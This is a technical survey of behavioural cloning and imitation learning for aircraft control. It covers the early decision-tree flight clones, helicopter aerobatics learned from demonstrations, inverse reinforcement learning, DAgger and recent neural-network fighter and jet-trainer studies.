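Whenever a subject changed a control, the simulator logged the action and the state of the aircraft, including its bank, pitch, heading, airspeed, rate of climb and position. A flight could produce up to 1,000 such events, and the 90 flights produced about 90,000.

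The learning program had to match each action to whatever had prompted it, but Bain and Sammut (2001) point out in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* that nobody can know what that was. People take at least a second to respond to something sudden, but a pilot who sees where the aircraft is heading may prepare the response in advance. The researchers therefore used a fixed delay, pairing each action with the aircraft's state about a second earlier. They also filtered the stick movements. A pilot who wants to bank pushes the stick over and then centres it, so a raw log consists largely of positions the stick was passing through. The filter kept only the steady positions and the extremes.

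Each clone was built from one subject's recordings, because people fly the same plan differently; one may hold altitude with the throttle and another with the elevator. A clone had 28 decision trees, with one each for the elevator, ailerons, throttle and flaps in each of the seven stages.

A decision tree is a set of nested yes-or-no tests on the state, with an action at the end of each branch. The researchers grew theirs with C4.5, a standard program by the Australian computer scientist Ross Quinlan. It looks for the test that best separates the recorded actions, splits the records by that test, and repeats the process on each part. Suppose the pilot pulled the stick back in 50 of 100 take-off records and left it level in the other 50. Without a test, identifying the action in a record takes one bit of information. If the test "is the nose more than 4 degrees up?" puts 45 of the "level"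 records and 5 of the "pull" records on one side, and the reverse on the other, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.47 bits. The information gain is therefore about 0.53 bits. C4.5 ranks tests by this gain, with an adjustment for tests that split the data into many pieces.

A tree that keeps splitting will eventually reproduce every twitch of the pilot's hand. To prevent this, the researchers pruned the lower branches a little at a time, testing each version in the simulator until one could no longer control the aircraft, and kept the smallest tree that could. They converted the trees into program code, delayed the output by the same interval as in the recordings, and averaged successive commands so that the stick could not jump. Hand-written code decided when one stage ended and the next began.

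The autopilots could fly the whole circuit, including the landing, which was impressive for programs without any equations of flight. However, people had divided the flight into stages, chosen the variables and decided when to switch from one stage to the next.

Some of the rules are short enough to read. The take-off rule for one subject's elevator keeps the stick level if the nose is more than 4 degrees up, and otherwise pulls back firmly as soon as the aircraft is moving. Because of the delay, the nose usually reaches 11 degrees, which is close to the subject's own flying. A student who treated 4 degrees as the pilot's target would therefore fly a different take-off.

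In the left turn, a simplified version of the aileron tree rolls the aircraft left until the bank exceeds 8 degrees, and rolls it gently back once the heading passes 114 degrees. The elevator tree leaves the stick level up to 2 degrees of bank, pulls gently between 2 and 10, and pulls harder beyond that. Nobody linked the two trees, but the pull follows the roll because the elevator tree reacts to the bank. Interviews had failed to produce numbers like these. However, two strengths of pull would be far too coarse for the level turn at 80 degrees of bank.

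### A rule with cause and effect reversed

One induced rule set full thrust because airspeed was high. A pilot would say that the aircraft was fast because the throttle was open.

The mistake arises because the program can use any other column in the log to predict the throttle setting, including quantities that the throttle itself affects. A pilot taking off opens the throttle once and leaves it open while the aircraft gathers speed, so nearly all the records with high airspeed also have full thrust. The one-second delay does not remove this association, because the throttle had usually been open for much longer than a second.

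A rule that predicts the pilot's throttle setting from airspeed works well on a recorded flight, but a clone that relied on it alone would sit on the runway at zero airspeed and never open the throttle. If the aircraft lost speed in the air, a pilot would add power, but the clone would not. More recordings of normal flights would only strengthen the association between speed and thrust. The researcher needs flights in which high speed and high thrust don't always occur together, or has to specify which quantities the program may treat as causes. Programs that learn rewards from people's comparisons can rely on misleading features in much the same way.

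### The F-16 clone that flew more tightly than its teacher

Rui Camacho, then at the Turing Institute in Glasgow, applied the method to a simulated F-16. Michie and Camacho compare the clone to a committee of "subpilots", each a specialist in one control, under a chairman who knows only the order of the mission's stages and how to recognise when each one starts. The F-16 autopilot had 72 of these learned behaviours and controlled the aircraft more tightly than the person it copied.

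Michie and his colleagues had first seen this "clean-up effect" in pole balancing, and it also appeared with the Cessna and simulated dockside cranes. The usual explanation is pruning. If, at a certain bank error, the pilot moves the stick by the right amount in 70 recordings out of 100 and by various wrong amounts in the other 30, a pruned tree has a single leaf for all 100. It outputs the most common action every time, so the clone does not reproduce the pilot's lapses of attention. Pruning removes only mistakes that vary, so the clone of a pilot who always pulls late will do the same.

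A clone can also control more tightly without handling better. Bratko compared the student's pole balancing with that of the student's clone. The clone balanced the pole rather well, but it reversed the force on the cart about five times as often as the student did, and its motion looked more like the textbook controller's than the student's. A clone of a pilot could likewise hold altitude to within a few feet by constantly nudging the stick, and an instructor would not recognise the flying as that pilot's.

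Camacho later gave a less favourable account of the F-16 work. In *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones*, Camacho and Brazdil (2001) state that the controllers from both the 1992 and the 1994 experiments lacked robustness and were very complex. They suggest that the underlying model was also an implausible account of human thinking, because it required the pilot to have memorised a control setting for every situation.

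### How small errors build up

Clones were brittle. A change in the starting conditions or a disturbance during the task could make them fail completely. Bratko adds that the method did not reliably produce a working clone from a given set of recordings.

A good pilot's log contains mostly good situations. If a clone makes a small mistake, the aircraft enters a state slightly outside the log, where the clone's next action is less likely to be right, and so it drifts further away. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. Let ε be the chance that the clone chooses wrongly in a state of the kind the expert visits, and let T be the number of decisions in the flight. Each wrong decision costs 1. By decision t, the chance that the clone has already gone wrong is at most tε. In the worst case it never recovers, and every later decision costs 1 as well. The expected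 cost is then at most

ε + 2ε + 3ε + … + Tε = εT(T + 1)/2,

which is no more than T²ε. *ESE6510 Intro BC*, a set of course slides, gives a similar argument in terms of the distance between the clone's path and the expert's.

At 50 decisions a second, a 20-second manoeuvre has T = 1,000. With an error rate of 0.001, T²ε is also 1,000, the same as if every decision were wrong, so the bound guarantees nothing. A clone that never recovered from its first error would complete the manoeuvre without one about 37 per cent of the time, and on average it would spend 368 decisions off course. A clone with the same error rate that recovered immediately from each error would average only 1.

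A log of smooth flying contains hardly any examples of how to return to the right altitude and heading, because a pilot who has reached them in still air need do nothing more. Sammut describes a remedy by Arentz (1994), who added random disturbances such as turbulence to the simulator while the pilot was flying. The log then included the pilot's corrections, and the clone handled changes in conditions better. Ross and Bagnell's later method, DAgger, has the expert supply the right actions for states that the clone itself has reached.

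### Learning corrections instead of settings

Camacho changed what the clone had to learn. His "incremental correction" model assumes that a pilot mostly leaves the controls alone, and acts when something departs from its intended value. The clone first decides whether the situation needs a change:

change in control = 0, if the situation is acceptable;
change in control = f(state, goals, other controls), if it is not.

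After a change, the clone waits for the effect to show before deciding again. In a level turn, the bank angle, altitude and climb rate are goals to hold throughout, and the final heading is a goal to reach. Because the clone responds to deviations from these goals and not to the altitude itself, it can also fly a turn at a different bank angle or altitude.

For the test, Camacho flew 90 level left turns in a simulated F-16, using only instruments and with randomly chosen goals. The program learned from half of them. He left a control alone 36 times as often as he moved it, so a program that always predicted "do nothing" would have been right 97 per cent of the time. Camacho and Brazdil therefore trained the first decision, whether to move the control, on equal numbers of both cases.

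They used two tree-learning programs, C4.5 and CART. CART can predict the size of a correction as a number and can test weighted combinations of variables. The table gives the average deviation from the goals on the 45 turns that the programs had not learned from.

| | Camacho | C4.5 clone | CART clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude (feet) | 21 | 34 | 14 |
| Climb rate (feet per minute) | 194 | 94 | 104 |
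| Bank (degrees) | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The C4.5 clone flew all 90 missions without crashing, which was the definition of success. The CART clone performed better than its teacher on all three measures. These are the clearest figures for the clean-up effect in an F-16, though the teacher was a computer scientist at a workstation and the task was a single manoeuvre. CART's trees were much smaller than C4.5's. Its tree for the size of an elevator correction had 15 nodes, compared with 143, but each node was harder to read because it could contain an equation.

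Two further results show that a clone's accuracy on recordings is a poor guide to how well it flies. The output of the trees that determined whether to act differed from Camacho's choice in 37 to 42 per cent of test cases, but the clones still flew well. Moving the stick a tenth of a second early counts as an error but hardly disturbs the aircraft, and the next correction can compensate. A third program, which expressed its rules in logic with linear equations for the size of each correction, predicted Camacho's corrections slightly better than CART did but could not fly the 90 missions. When the aircraft strayed beyond the recorded range, the equations produced very large control movements and the flight became unstable. Camacho and Brazdil were considering a cap on the equations' output.

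### Separating the goal from the means

Michie argued in *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills* that machine learning had neglected goals and subgoals because researchers were preoccupied with performance. A clone of the 1992 type encodes what the pilot did at a certain height and speed, but not the pilot's goal, such as gaining height.

Bain and Sammut's GRAIL system split the task into two sets of learned rules. One set predicts the effect of a control, for example that a certain elevator setting raises the nose by 3 units a second. The other predicts the pilot's goal, such as the pitch angle to aim for at a given distance and height. The controller compares the goal with the present state and picks the action whose effect comes closest to closing the gap. For take-off, this cut the program from 221 lines to 65 and the number of recorded flights from 30 to 1. For landing, it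 cut the program from 8,542 lines to 680 and the flights from 30 to 5. However, GRAIL could only make a reasonable approach to the runway, whereas the older clone had landed. GRAIL sampled the flights at a fixed rate, so the number of examples fell much less than the number of flights.

Andrew Isaac and Claude Sammut (2003), in *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, also split the learning into two steps, using a more realistic aircraft simulation and manoeuvres in turbulence. Their program first learned which values the pilot aimed for, then learned control rules for reaching them.

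In Ljubljana, Dorian Šuc and Ivan Bratko had been inferring subgoals from recordings of crane operators. They then joined Sammut to try the idea on flying. Šuc, Bratko and Sammut, in *Learning to Fly Simple and Robust* (2004), object that the earlier goal-directed clones still took their control rules directly from what the human did. Their own controller copies only the path. It learns a general description of the pilot's trajectory and a separate model of how the aircraft responds, then searches for the action that fits:

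action = the A that minimises the difference between model(state, A) and the desired trajectory.

The aircraft was a simulated Pilatus PC-9, a turboprop trainer, with a flight model from Australia's defence research organisation. Three pilots flew a left-hand circuit through eight square "windows" in the sky, each 200 feet across, and landed. From three example flights the program learned a model of the aircraft's response one second ahead. For roll it was

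next roll = 0.994 × roll − 0.003 × airspeed + 2.773 × stick + 0.155.

If the wings are level, the airspeed is 100 and the trajectory calls for 5 degrees of left bank (−5), solving for the stick gives −1.75 in the simulator's units. If a gust has just tipped the aircraft 3 degrees to the right, the result is −2.83. The controller calculates the recovery from the model, so it needs no recording of a pilot in that position. On another flight, the roll predictions were wrong by 0.43 degrees on average. Šuc and colleagues found that such errors did little harm as long as the model had the correct direction for each effect.

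The rules described the trajectory only by the direction in which quantities change. For some recordings, roll decreased as the angle to the next window increased, and pitch decreased as the window's elevation angle increased. In the simulator's sign convention, this means that the aircraft turns towards the window and climbs if the window is higher, more steeply for larger angles. The rules from a more experienced pilot also took account of the flaps. Šuc and colleagues report that the resulting clones were simpler, more robust and easier to understand than direct copies. However, the airspeed rule depended on position relative to the runway and might not suit another circuit.

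These rules are easy to read, but a pilot could have stated them in an interview. They leave out how far to bank for a given angle, which pilots find hard to put into words. The program had to convert the rules into numbers before it could fly.

### Asking the pilot again

Other attempts to improve on the clones went back to asking the expert for information. In David Stirling's CHURPS method (1995), the expert first estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly each control affected each goal. The program used these estimates to work out which control should correct each deviation and what to do if a control failed. A conventional feedback controller then made the corrections. According to Bain and Sammut, the resulting controllers were smoother and more robust than the clones, but the method needed much more help from the expert. For the left turn, the 1992 subjects had been told only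 where to start and which heading to reach, whereas CHURPS had to be given a bank angle of 25 degrees, plus or minus 2, and targets with tolerances for pitch, airspeed and climb.

In *Acquiring Control Knowledge from Examples Using Ripple-down Rules and Machine learning*, Shiraz and Sammut let the pilot correct the autopilot during the flight. At first the autopilot does nothing, so the aircraft sits on the runway until the pilot adds a rule to open the throttle. When the aircraft then fails to lift off, the pilot pauses the simulation again. The screen shows the current instrument readings beside those for which the pilot wrote the active rule. The pilot marks the differences that matter, and the program uses them to build an exception to that rule. If the pilot cannot say what is wrong, they can take the controls and fly that part, and a learning program uses the recording to extend the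 rules.

All the subjects, from novices to people skilled at flying games, built working controllers. They could write rules for most of the flight, but some found it easier to demonstrate the difficult parts, especially the landing. Even when people could say when a rule should apply, they had trouble giving the exact elevator or aileron value it should set, so Shiraz and Sammut provided an on-screen slider in place of a joystick.

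In *Learning to Fly by Combining Reinforcement Learning with Behavioural Cloning*, Eduardo Morales and Sammut (2004) used practice in a simulator to improve a clone learned from recorded flights. They described the aircraft's situation in broad terms, such as where the target lay relative to the nose, and used the recordings to learn which actions people had taken in each situation. The recordings often contained several conflicting actions for the same situation. Reinforcement learning tried these alternatives in the simulator and kept those that led to the highest return, whereas a pruned decision tree would have kept the most common action. The search was manageable because the program chose among a few human actions instead of every possible stick position. The resulting policy could fly through different points in space and under different levels of turbulence. It did not have to repeat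 the pilot's habits, but the researchers had to write a reward because the recordings did not contain one.

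## Learning manoeuvres from demonstrations, 2001 to 2026

Model helicopters were the first real aircraft to fly aerobatics derived from recordings of a pilot. They carry nobody, a crash costs little, and they are unusually agile. In *Autonomous Aerobatic Maneuvering of Miniature Helicopters*, Gavrilets (2003) explains that as a helicopter shrinks, its resistance to rotation falls with the fifth power of its size, but its thrust falls only with the third. Some models produce two to three times their weight in thrust, and many can fly upside down. They are also unstable, so a program that replayed a pilot's stick movements without correcting errors would soon lose control.

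### From stick movements to a template

Gavrilets's group at MIT fitted sensors and a computer to a competition helicopter with a five-foot rotor. They recorded a pilot flying repeated axial rolls, in which the helicopter turns once about its long axis. The pilot's inputs had a simple structure. Sideways stick set the roll rate. The collective, which changes the pitch of all the rotor blades together, followed the roll angle, because thrust that holds up an upright helicopter pushes an inverted one towards the ground.

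Gavrilets approximated the pilot's roll-rate command with a template made of a few straight lines, and a feedback controller made the helicopter follow it. The split-S, in which the aircraft rolls upside down and pulls through half a loop to exit lower and in the opposite direction, needed one template for roll rate and another for pitch rate.

Each manoeuvre had its own entry conditions, such as speed and altitude. Conventional controllers held steady flight before the manoeuvre and restored it afterwards. These controllers keep running totals of past errors. In *Human-inspired control logic for automated maneuvering of miniature helicopter*, Gavrilets, Mettler and Feron describe resetting the totals at each handover so that the controls did not jump. The helicopter flew rolls and split-S manoeuvres, and once went straight from a split-S into a hammerhead, a vertical climb that ends in a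 pivot and a dive. Gavrilets knew of no earlier report of a helicopter of any size flying aerobatics under computer control alone.

The templates keep the pilot's plan and leave the corrections to feedback, so a small error does not take the helicopter into states that the pilot never demonstrated. But engineers found the pattern by studying plots, and each new manoeuvre needed fresh analysis. Some manoeuvres had no pilot's version to study. In *Experiments with small helicopter automated landings at unusual attitudes*, Bayraktar and Feron (2007) landed small helicopters on surfaces pitched at up to 60 degrees. They could not extract the landing from manual flights because its attitude requirements were so strict.

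### Several imperfect flights, one intended trajectory

Researchers at Stanford automated more of this analysis. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006) describes their first aerobatic flights. The team used a pilot's flying to help find a model of the helicopter's dynamics and a reward function. The resulting controller flew a forward flip, a sideways roll and two kinds of "funnel", a steep sideways circle with the nose or tail pointing inwards.

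Harder manoeuvres needed a better target trajectory. An engineer specifying a flip by hand has to choose the attitude, position and speed at every instant, and the helicopter has to be able to fly the result. A pilot can demonstrate the flip instead, but will rarely fly it exactly as intended. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, assumed that an expert's flights go wrong in different ways, so several together reveal the intended trajectory. Live Science's *Robot Helicopter Teaches Itself How to Fly* names the expert as Garett Oku, a radio-control pilot.

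Averaging the flights moment by moment does not work, because the pilot flies faster on some occasions than on others. Suppose that two perfect loops, each 20 metres high, take 4 and 5 seconds. After 4 seconds the first helicopter is back at the bottom and the second is still 6.9 metres up, so the average is at 3.5 metres, and the averaged path is not a loop at all. Abbeel and colleagues therefore treated each demonstration as a noisy copy of one hidden trajectory, stretched or compressed in time:

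z(t + 1) = f(z(t)) + noise,

y_k(j) = z(τ_k(j)) + noise.

Here z is the intended trajectory and f is the model of the helicopter's dynamics. The j-th sample of demonstration k is y_k(j), and τ_k(j) is the corresponding time in the intended trajectory. The first equation keeps the estimated trajectory close to one the helicopter can fly. The second allows each demonstration to deviate from the intended trajectory and to run faster or slower than it.

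Both the intended trajectory z and the alignment τ are unknown at the start, so the program estimates them in turn. Starting from a rough alignment, it estimates the trajectory with a Kalman smoother, which weighs the noisy recordings against the model's predictions. It then holds that trajectory fixed, finds the best alignment for each demonstration, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Engineers can add knowledge, for example that a flip "in place" should not drift. Otherwise the program would treat any mistake the pilot made every time as part of the intended trajectory.

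The procedure began with 20 minutes of flying, logged 100 times a second, in which the pilot moved each control abruptly. The researchers used this data to build a crude dynamics model, which they used for every manoeuvre. The pilot then demonstrated each new manoeuvre about ten times. The researchers kept the better flights, typically about five, so the method still needed someone who could recognise a good flight.

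In aggressive manoeuvres, the crude model's predictions of vertical acceleration were wrong by as much as 3 g. Abbeel and colleagues blamed this mainly on the model's description of the helicopter's state, which left out the air that the rotor had set in motion. They could not measure that air, but the helicopter had recently done much the same things each time it reached a given point in a flip, so the model's errors at that point should be similar across the aligned demonstrations. The program therefore learned a separate correction for each part of the trajectory.

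The controller then minimised a cost of roughly this form:

total cost = sum over time of [(x − x*)ᵀQ(x − x*) + uᵀRu],

where x is the helicopter's state, x* is the target state, u is the control input, and the matrices Q and R set how much each error and each control movement costs. Before the flight, a standard method called the linear quadratic regulator worked backwards from the end of the manoeuvre to estimate the cost still to come from each point. In the air, the controller planned again at every step over a short period ahead, using those estimates for everything beyond it. If the flight was unsatisfactory, the team added its data to the dynamics model and tried again.

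Abbeel and colleagues could teach the helicopter a new manoeuvre in less than an hour. It flew continuous flips and rolls, loops, stall turns, landings with no engine power, and complete air shows. It also flew "chaos", in which it keeps flipping in place while pirouetting, after the pilot had demonstrated only ordinary flips. When it repeated manoeuvres without a pause, it had to correct its errors during them rather than in a hover afterwards.

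The developers state that the controllers flew as well as the expert and often better. This is their own assessment, but they used a real helicopter and published films and flight logs for others to examine. The method would transfer only in part to a fast jet. Textbook models predict the behaviour of most aeroplanes better than that of helicopters, which would make the first step easier. However, improving the model by flying the manoeuvre badly and trying again is much less acceptable in a jet.

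### Why one pilot fits many reward functions

Abbeel and colleagues found that a fairly wide range of reward functions worked once they had inferred the target trajectory, probably because the helicopter could fly something very close to it. This was often not the case with hand-specified targets. The exact reward weights therefore mattered little for repeating a demonstrated manoeuvre, but they matter far more when a program has to fly in new conditions or score someone else's flight.

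Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reward itself. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined the problem as finding a reward function under which no other policy has a higher expected return than the pilot's. They pointed out that too many reward functions meet this condition, including one that is zero everywhere, because every policy then has the same expected return.

Demonstrations can also fail to distinguish between less trivial rewards. Suppose a reward gives one point for each degree a jet turns towards its final heading and subtracts one for each degree it turns back. Every completed 180-degree turn then earns 180 points, whatever happens on the way. Adding this reward to any other doesn't change how completed turns rank, so no demonstration could show whether the pilot cared about steady progress.

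Demonstrations also constrain the weights only loosely. Take the two invented flights of the level turn again: A was 5 metres off in height and 20 metres per second slow, and B was 30 metres off and 5 metres per second slow. Let h be the penalty per second for each 10 metres of height error, and v the penalty for each 5 metres per second of lost speed. If the pilot chose A when B was possible, then

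0.5h + 4v < 3h + v, so h > 1.2v.

A value of h just above 1.2v fits as well as a value of 100v. Suppose the pilot could also have flown C, with 2 metres of height error and 25 metres per second of lost speed. Choosing A over C implies that h is less than about 3.3v. Each rejected alternative narrows the range, but the program needs a model of the jet to determine which alternatives were possible. The method also assumes that the pilot flew A on purpose.

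Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008, relaxes this last assumption. In its simplest form it makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to e^return, so a flight that scores one point less is about 2.7 times less likely, but not impossible. The program then searches for the reward weights that make the recorded flights most probable. It can only weight the quantities the engineer has given it. If smoothness is not among them, the program will fit a smooth pilot's choices using other quantities.

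Ambiguity in the inferred reward may do no harm if the goal is only imitation. Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004 that if the return is a weighted sum of totals, such as total height error and total lost speed, a policy that matches the pilot's totals gets the same return whatever the true weights are. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the inferred reward is used to score flights unlike the demonstrations. A log in which the pilot never lost 100 metres in a turn contains little evidence of how bad that would be. With preference learning, people can judge such flights directly.

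In air combat, researchers have used inverse reinforcement learning more to speed up training than to explain pilots' behaviour. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Kong and colleagues, who used maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to add intermediate rewards to a task where rewards were otherwise rare.

### Neural networks trained on pilots' flights

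Most recent work on cloning uses neural networks instead of decision trees. A neural network computes its output through layers of weighted sums, and training adjusts the weights until the output is close to the pilot's recorded action. The network can produce finely graded control movements, which the trees of 1992 could not, but nobody can read its weights as rules.

Haitham Baomar and Peter Bentley of University College London began publishing work on an "Intelligent Autopilot System" in 2016. A human pilot demonstrated each task in X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator, and small neural networks learned the controls for separate parts of the flight. The early version learned take-off and climb from a small number of examples and imitated the pilot's rapid stabilising movements in storms. Later versions flew airliners through emergencies and complete flights, including landings in strong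 winds. Like the *Learning to Fly* team, Baomar and Bentley kept each learned task small and used a hand-written program to select the networks for each stage. The system flew only airliner tasks, which included no hard manoeuvring.

*Augmenting Flight Training with AI to Efficiently Train Pilots* (2022) describes a network trained to imitate 12.5 minutes of expert flying in X-Plane, recorded in 25 trials of 30 seconds each. The network was meant to give students feedback on their own attempts, but the task was only straight and level flight, which is a small part of what a jet instructor has to judge.

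The Swedish Defence Research Agency applied cloning to simulated fighters. A human pilot flew in VBS3, a military combat simulator, using a joystick and a computer screen, and a three-layer network learned to reproduce the joystick commands. Viktor Sandström developed the clone in a master's thesis, *On the Efficiency of Transfer Learning in a Fighter Pilot Behavior Modelling*, and published it with colleagues in 2022 as *Fighter Pilot Behavior Cloning*. *Deep learning with limited data* (Luotsinen, Kamrani and colleagues, 2021) reports the results.

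The course had five waypoints 15 kilometres apart, with a turn of 72 degrees at each. The aircraft had to pass within 250 metres of each point, which allows an error in direction of about one degree. The network received the direction to the next waypoint, the aircraft's orientation and rates of change. Without the rates, it could not have distinguished steady level flight from the moment when a rolling aircraft's wings are level.

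The researchers tested whether a clone trained in one aircraft would need less data in another. They trained one network on a simulated Gripen and then on an F-22, and a second network on the F-22 alone. Each network flew the course three times, for a maximum of 15 waypoints.

| Share of the F-22 data used | Waypoints completed, F-22 training only | Waypoints completed, Gripen training first |
|---|---|---|
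| None | 0 | 3 |
| 25% | 4 | 9 |
| 50% | 4 | 9 |
| 75% | 7 | 15 |
| 100% | 15 | 15 |

Luotsinen and colleagues estimate that training first on the Gripen reduced the F-22 data needed by about a quarter, a rough figure because each entry rests on only three laps. Their second measure, how closely the aircraft passed each point compared with the pilot, varied so much that they called for a larger sample. With all the data, the network that had started on the Gripen missed the centres by 1.06 times the pilot's distance, and the other network by 2.36 times. The course mainly tests whether a clone can steer to a point without losing control, and hardly tests how well it turns.

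A clone is also hard to move into the simulator where pilots train. *Modeling Air Combat Behavior for Simulation-Based Pilot Training*, a survey of machine learning approaches, lists this as a significant challenge because simulators differ in their flight models and in the format of their inputs and outputs.

Larger networks have not removed the confusion of cause and effect that led a 1992 clone to set full thrust because airspeed was high. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a camera-based flight controller. On 5,000 held-out frames of expert flying, a cloned version predicted the first part of the expert's next velocity command with a median error of 0.02 metres per second. But it failed all 60 missions, crashing in just over half and running out of time in the rest.

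The researchers found the cause by swapping one input at a time between frames. Swapping the camera image or the goal changed the command by 0.01 metres per second, while swapping the previous command changed it by 0.85. The network had learned to repeat its last command, which was nearly always right in the recordings because an expert's commands change little from one moment to the next. When the researchers withheld the previous command, the network copied the measured velocity instead.

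### Correcting the clone where it goes wrong

Ross and Bagnell published DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", with Geoffrey Gordon in 2011 to stop a clone's errors from building up. It works in rounds:

1. Train a clone on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the clone fly, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, train again and repeat.

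If the expert can recover from a single mistake with little further error, the expected total error grows roughly in proportion to the length of the flight, rather than to the square of that length, as it can for an ordinary clone.

The third step is hard for a human pilot, who has to name the right stick position for an aircraft that is not responding to their hand. Subjects in Shiraz and Sammut's experiments had trouble giving exact control values even for their own rules. In a later variant, the pilot takes over when the clone is about to go wrong, and only those corrections enter the data. In the *Aero-VPA* experiments, the network still copied its last command after DAgger training when it was tested on expert frames.

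Sever, Demir and colleagues (2024), in *An Integrated Imitation and Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Robust Agile Aircraft Control*, used an automatic controller as the expert to imitate. The team, from Istanbul Technical University and Turkish Aerospace, wanted software to substitute for the scarce pilots who test prototype aircraft in simulators. The software had to fly a split-S and a chandelle, a climbing turn that reverses direction.

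Turkish Aerospace supplied a small number of flights that pilots had flown in a simulation of one of its aircraft. Sever and colleagues extracted the roll, pitch and yaw rates and used a controller to reproduce them in an open-source F-16 simulation at different speeds and altitudes. They report 56 simulated flights totalling 39,480 samples, although the grid of speeds and altitudes they describe would give 147 flights. They then trained a network to predict the control inputs from the previous 50 samples.

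The plain clone drifted off course, so the team added a confidence rule to DAgger. At each moment, the clone keeps control only if its error on every axis is below a fraction c of the rate the pilot used:

|desired rate − actual rate| < c × desired rate.

If c is 0.2 and the pilot was rolling at 60 degrees per second, the clone may be off by up to 12 degrees per second before the controller takes over. The program picks the c that lets the clone fly for longest while the aircraft remains stable. As published, the rule allows no error on an axis about which the pilot was not rotating, such as roll during the pull of a split-S. The program also records whichever command was flown, so the clone's actions enter the data whenever its errors are small enough. In ordinary DAgger, the expert labels those states too.

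The results, converted from mean squared errors into typical errors in rotation rate, are in degrees per second.

| Manoeuvre | Plain clone | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-S | 22 | 7 | 6 |
| Chandelle | 7 | 8 | 4 |

This is a clear improvement, especially in the split-S. But a constant error of 6 degrees per second would put the aircraft's attitude off by 60 degrees after ten seconds. The errors presumably cancel to some extent, but the measure does not show how much. The clone also did not learn how a pilot recovers, because the corrections came from a controller designed only to return the aircraft to the recorded rates.

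To move the clone back to the Turkish aircraft, Sever and colleagues froze most of the network and retrained about a tenth of its parameters on a single demonstration of 669 samples. The typical error was 4 degrees per second in the split-S and nearly 9 in the chandelle. They call this result exceptional generalisation, but they tested the clone at the same speed and altitude as that demonstration.

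When they made the aircraft heavier, the clone began both manoeuvres smoothly and failed to finish either. They then added a second network, trained by reinforcement learning, which made small changes to the clone's commands:

command = clone's command + 0.1 × correction.

The reward for each time step was the length of the step, reduced in proportion to the errors in the three rotation rates. Training flights ended early if the errors grew too large. After one to two hours of training, the combination completed both manoeuvres in the heavier aircraft with no new demonstrations. The evidence for this stage consists of plotted trajectories and a training curve. The method could still be useful to engineers who change a design every few weeks, since they would not have to recall the pilot each time.

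### Imitation combined with trial and error

Morales and Sammut had already improved a clone by practice in 2004. Since about 2016, researchers have combined the two in several other ways. Generative adversarial imitation trains a second network to tell the pilot's behaviour from the program's, and rewards the program for being hard to tell apart. Another approach adds a penalty for departing from the expert's action to the usual aim of a high return:

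training objective = predicted return − λ × (program's action − expert's action)².

λ determines how much of the expert's style the program keeps. A large λ produces something close to a clone, while a small one lets the program find its own methods. Engineers usually choose the value by experiment.

Li and colleagues combined expert data with reinforcement learning in Harfang3D, a simulated air combat environment. The program had to catch an opponent, keep it within 15 degrees of the direction of flight for five seconds, and fire its only missile. It succeeded in up to 100 per cent of trials and did better than imitation or reinforcement learning alone. The opponent flew straight, weaved or circled without reacting to the program. The program controlled the rudder, elevator, ailerons and missile but not the throttle, so it only partly controlled the trade of speed against height that makes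 a hard turn difficult. The high success rate is evidence of efficient training but a poor measure of how the aircraft handled on the way to the shot.

### One flight by a test pilot

Cilan, Demir and colleagues come closer to capturing handling skill in *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They work at Turkish Aerospace, and their system is for training pilots on the Hürjet, the company's advanced jet trainer. They argue that cloned aerobatics tend to be unstable, and that most earlier studies relied on volunteers with little or no real flying experience. They cite a clone of the Immelmann turn, a half loop followed by a half roll, that learned from 30 demonstrations. They also criticise a 2023 extension of that work, co-written by Rui Camacho, for learning from ordinary users of a consumer flight simulator.

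Cilan and colleagues collected their data from the company's test pilots, who flew in a sophisticated simulator. They used only one trajectory for each manoeuvre because such flights are expensive. Stanford's method could remove some of the pilot's mistakes by comparing demonstrations, but a program with only one flight cannot tell a mistake from an intention. Cilan and colleagues therefore warn that the pilot's example has to be exactly what the pilot wants.

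They reduced each flight to four quantities over time: roll angle, flight-path angle, heading and Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound). Flight-path angle measures how steeply the aircraft is climbing or descending. They preferred it to pitch, the angle of the nose, because two aircraft with the same pitch can follow different paths. They left out position so that the same record could be used in another place or another aircraft.

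The program never sees the pilot's stick movements. At each step it receives the present target for the four quantities, along with its speed, altitude, attitude, previous command and the share of the manoeuvre still to fly. It then chooses aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle commands. Each tracked quantity earns a score of

1 − e/(1 + e) = 1/(1 + e),

where e is the error divided by a scaling factor. With a factor of 5 degrees, an error of 1 degree scores 0.83, one of 5 degrees scores 0.5 and one of 20 degrees scores 0.2. The reward rises fastest near the target, so the program always has reason to remove the last degree of error.

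The reward is a weighted average of these scores, with a penalty for sharp changes in each of the four control commands from one step to the next. Without the penalty, a program can track the target closely by shaking the controls. The engineers chose the weights for each manoeuvre, giving more weight to the flight-path angle in a loop and to the roll angle in a barrel roll, in which the aircraft rolls while following a corkscrew path. The weights therefore reflect the engineers' judgement of which errors matter rather than the pilot's, though the engineers found that different weights could produce equally capable programs if the training settings were tuned enough.

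Each target also applies at a set time. In a 30-second loop, the flight path turns through 12 degrees every second, so a program that flew a perfect loop half a second late would incur the same penalty as one 6 degrees off, though an instructor might not notice the delay. To vary the size of the loop, the team gave the program a time-scaling factor that stretched or compressed the schedule. This worked within limits, since a 15-second loop would exceed the Hürjet's maximum pitch rate, but it lengthened training considerably.

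The team trained programs for simulated F-16 and Hürjet aircraft to fly a loop, an Immelmann turn and a barrel roll, and report similar learning on 27 more pilot trajectories. The programs could start in any direction and fly one manoeuvre straight after another. Changing the starting altitude from the usual 4,000 feet distorted manoeuvres that involve little change of height, such as the barrel roll, because training had covered too few altitudes. Longer manoeuvres were harder, and tuning the training settings could take up to a week.

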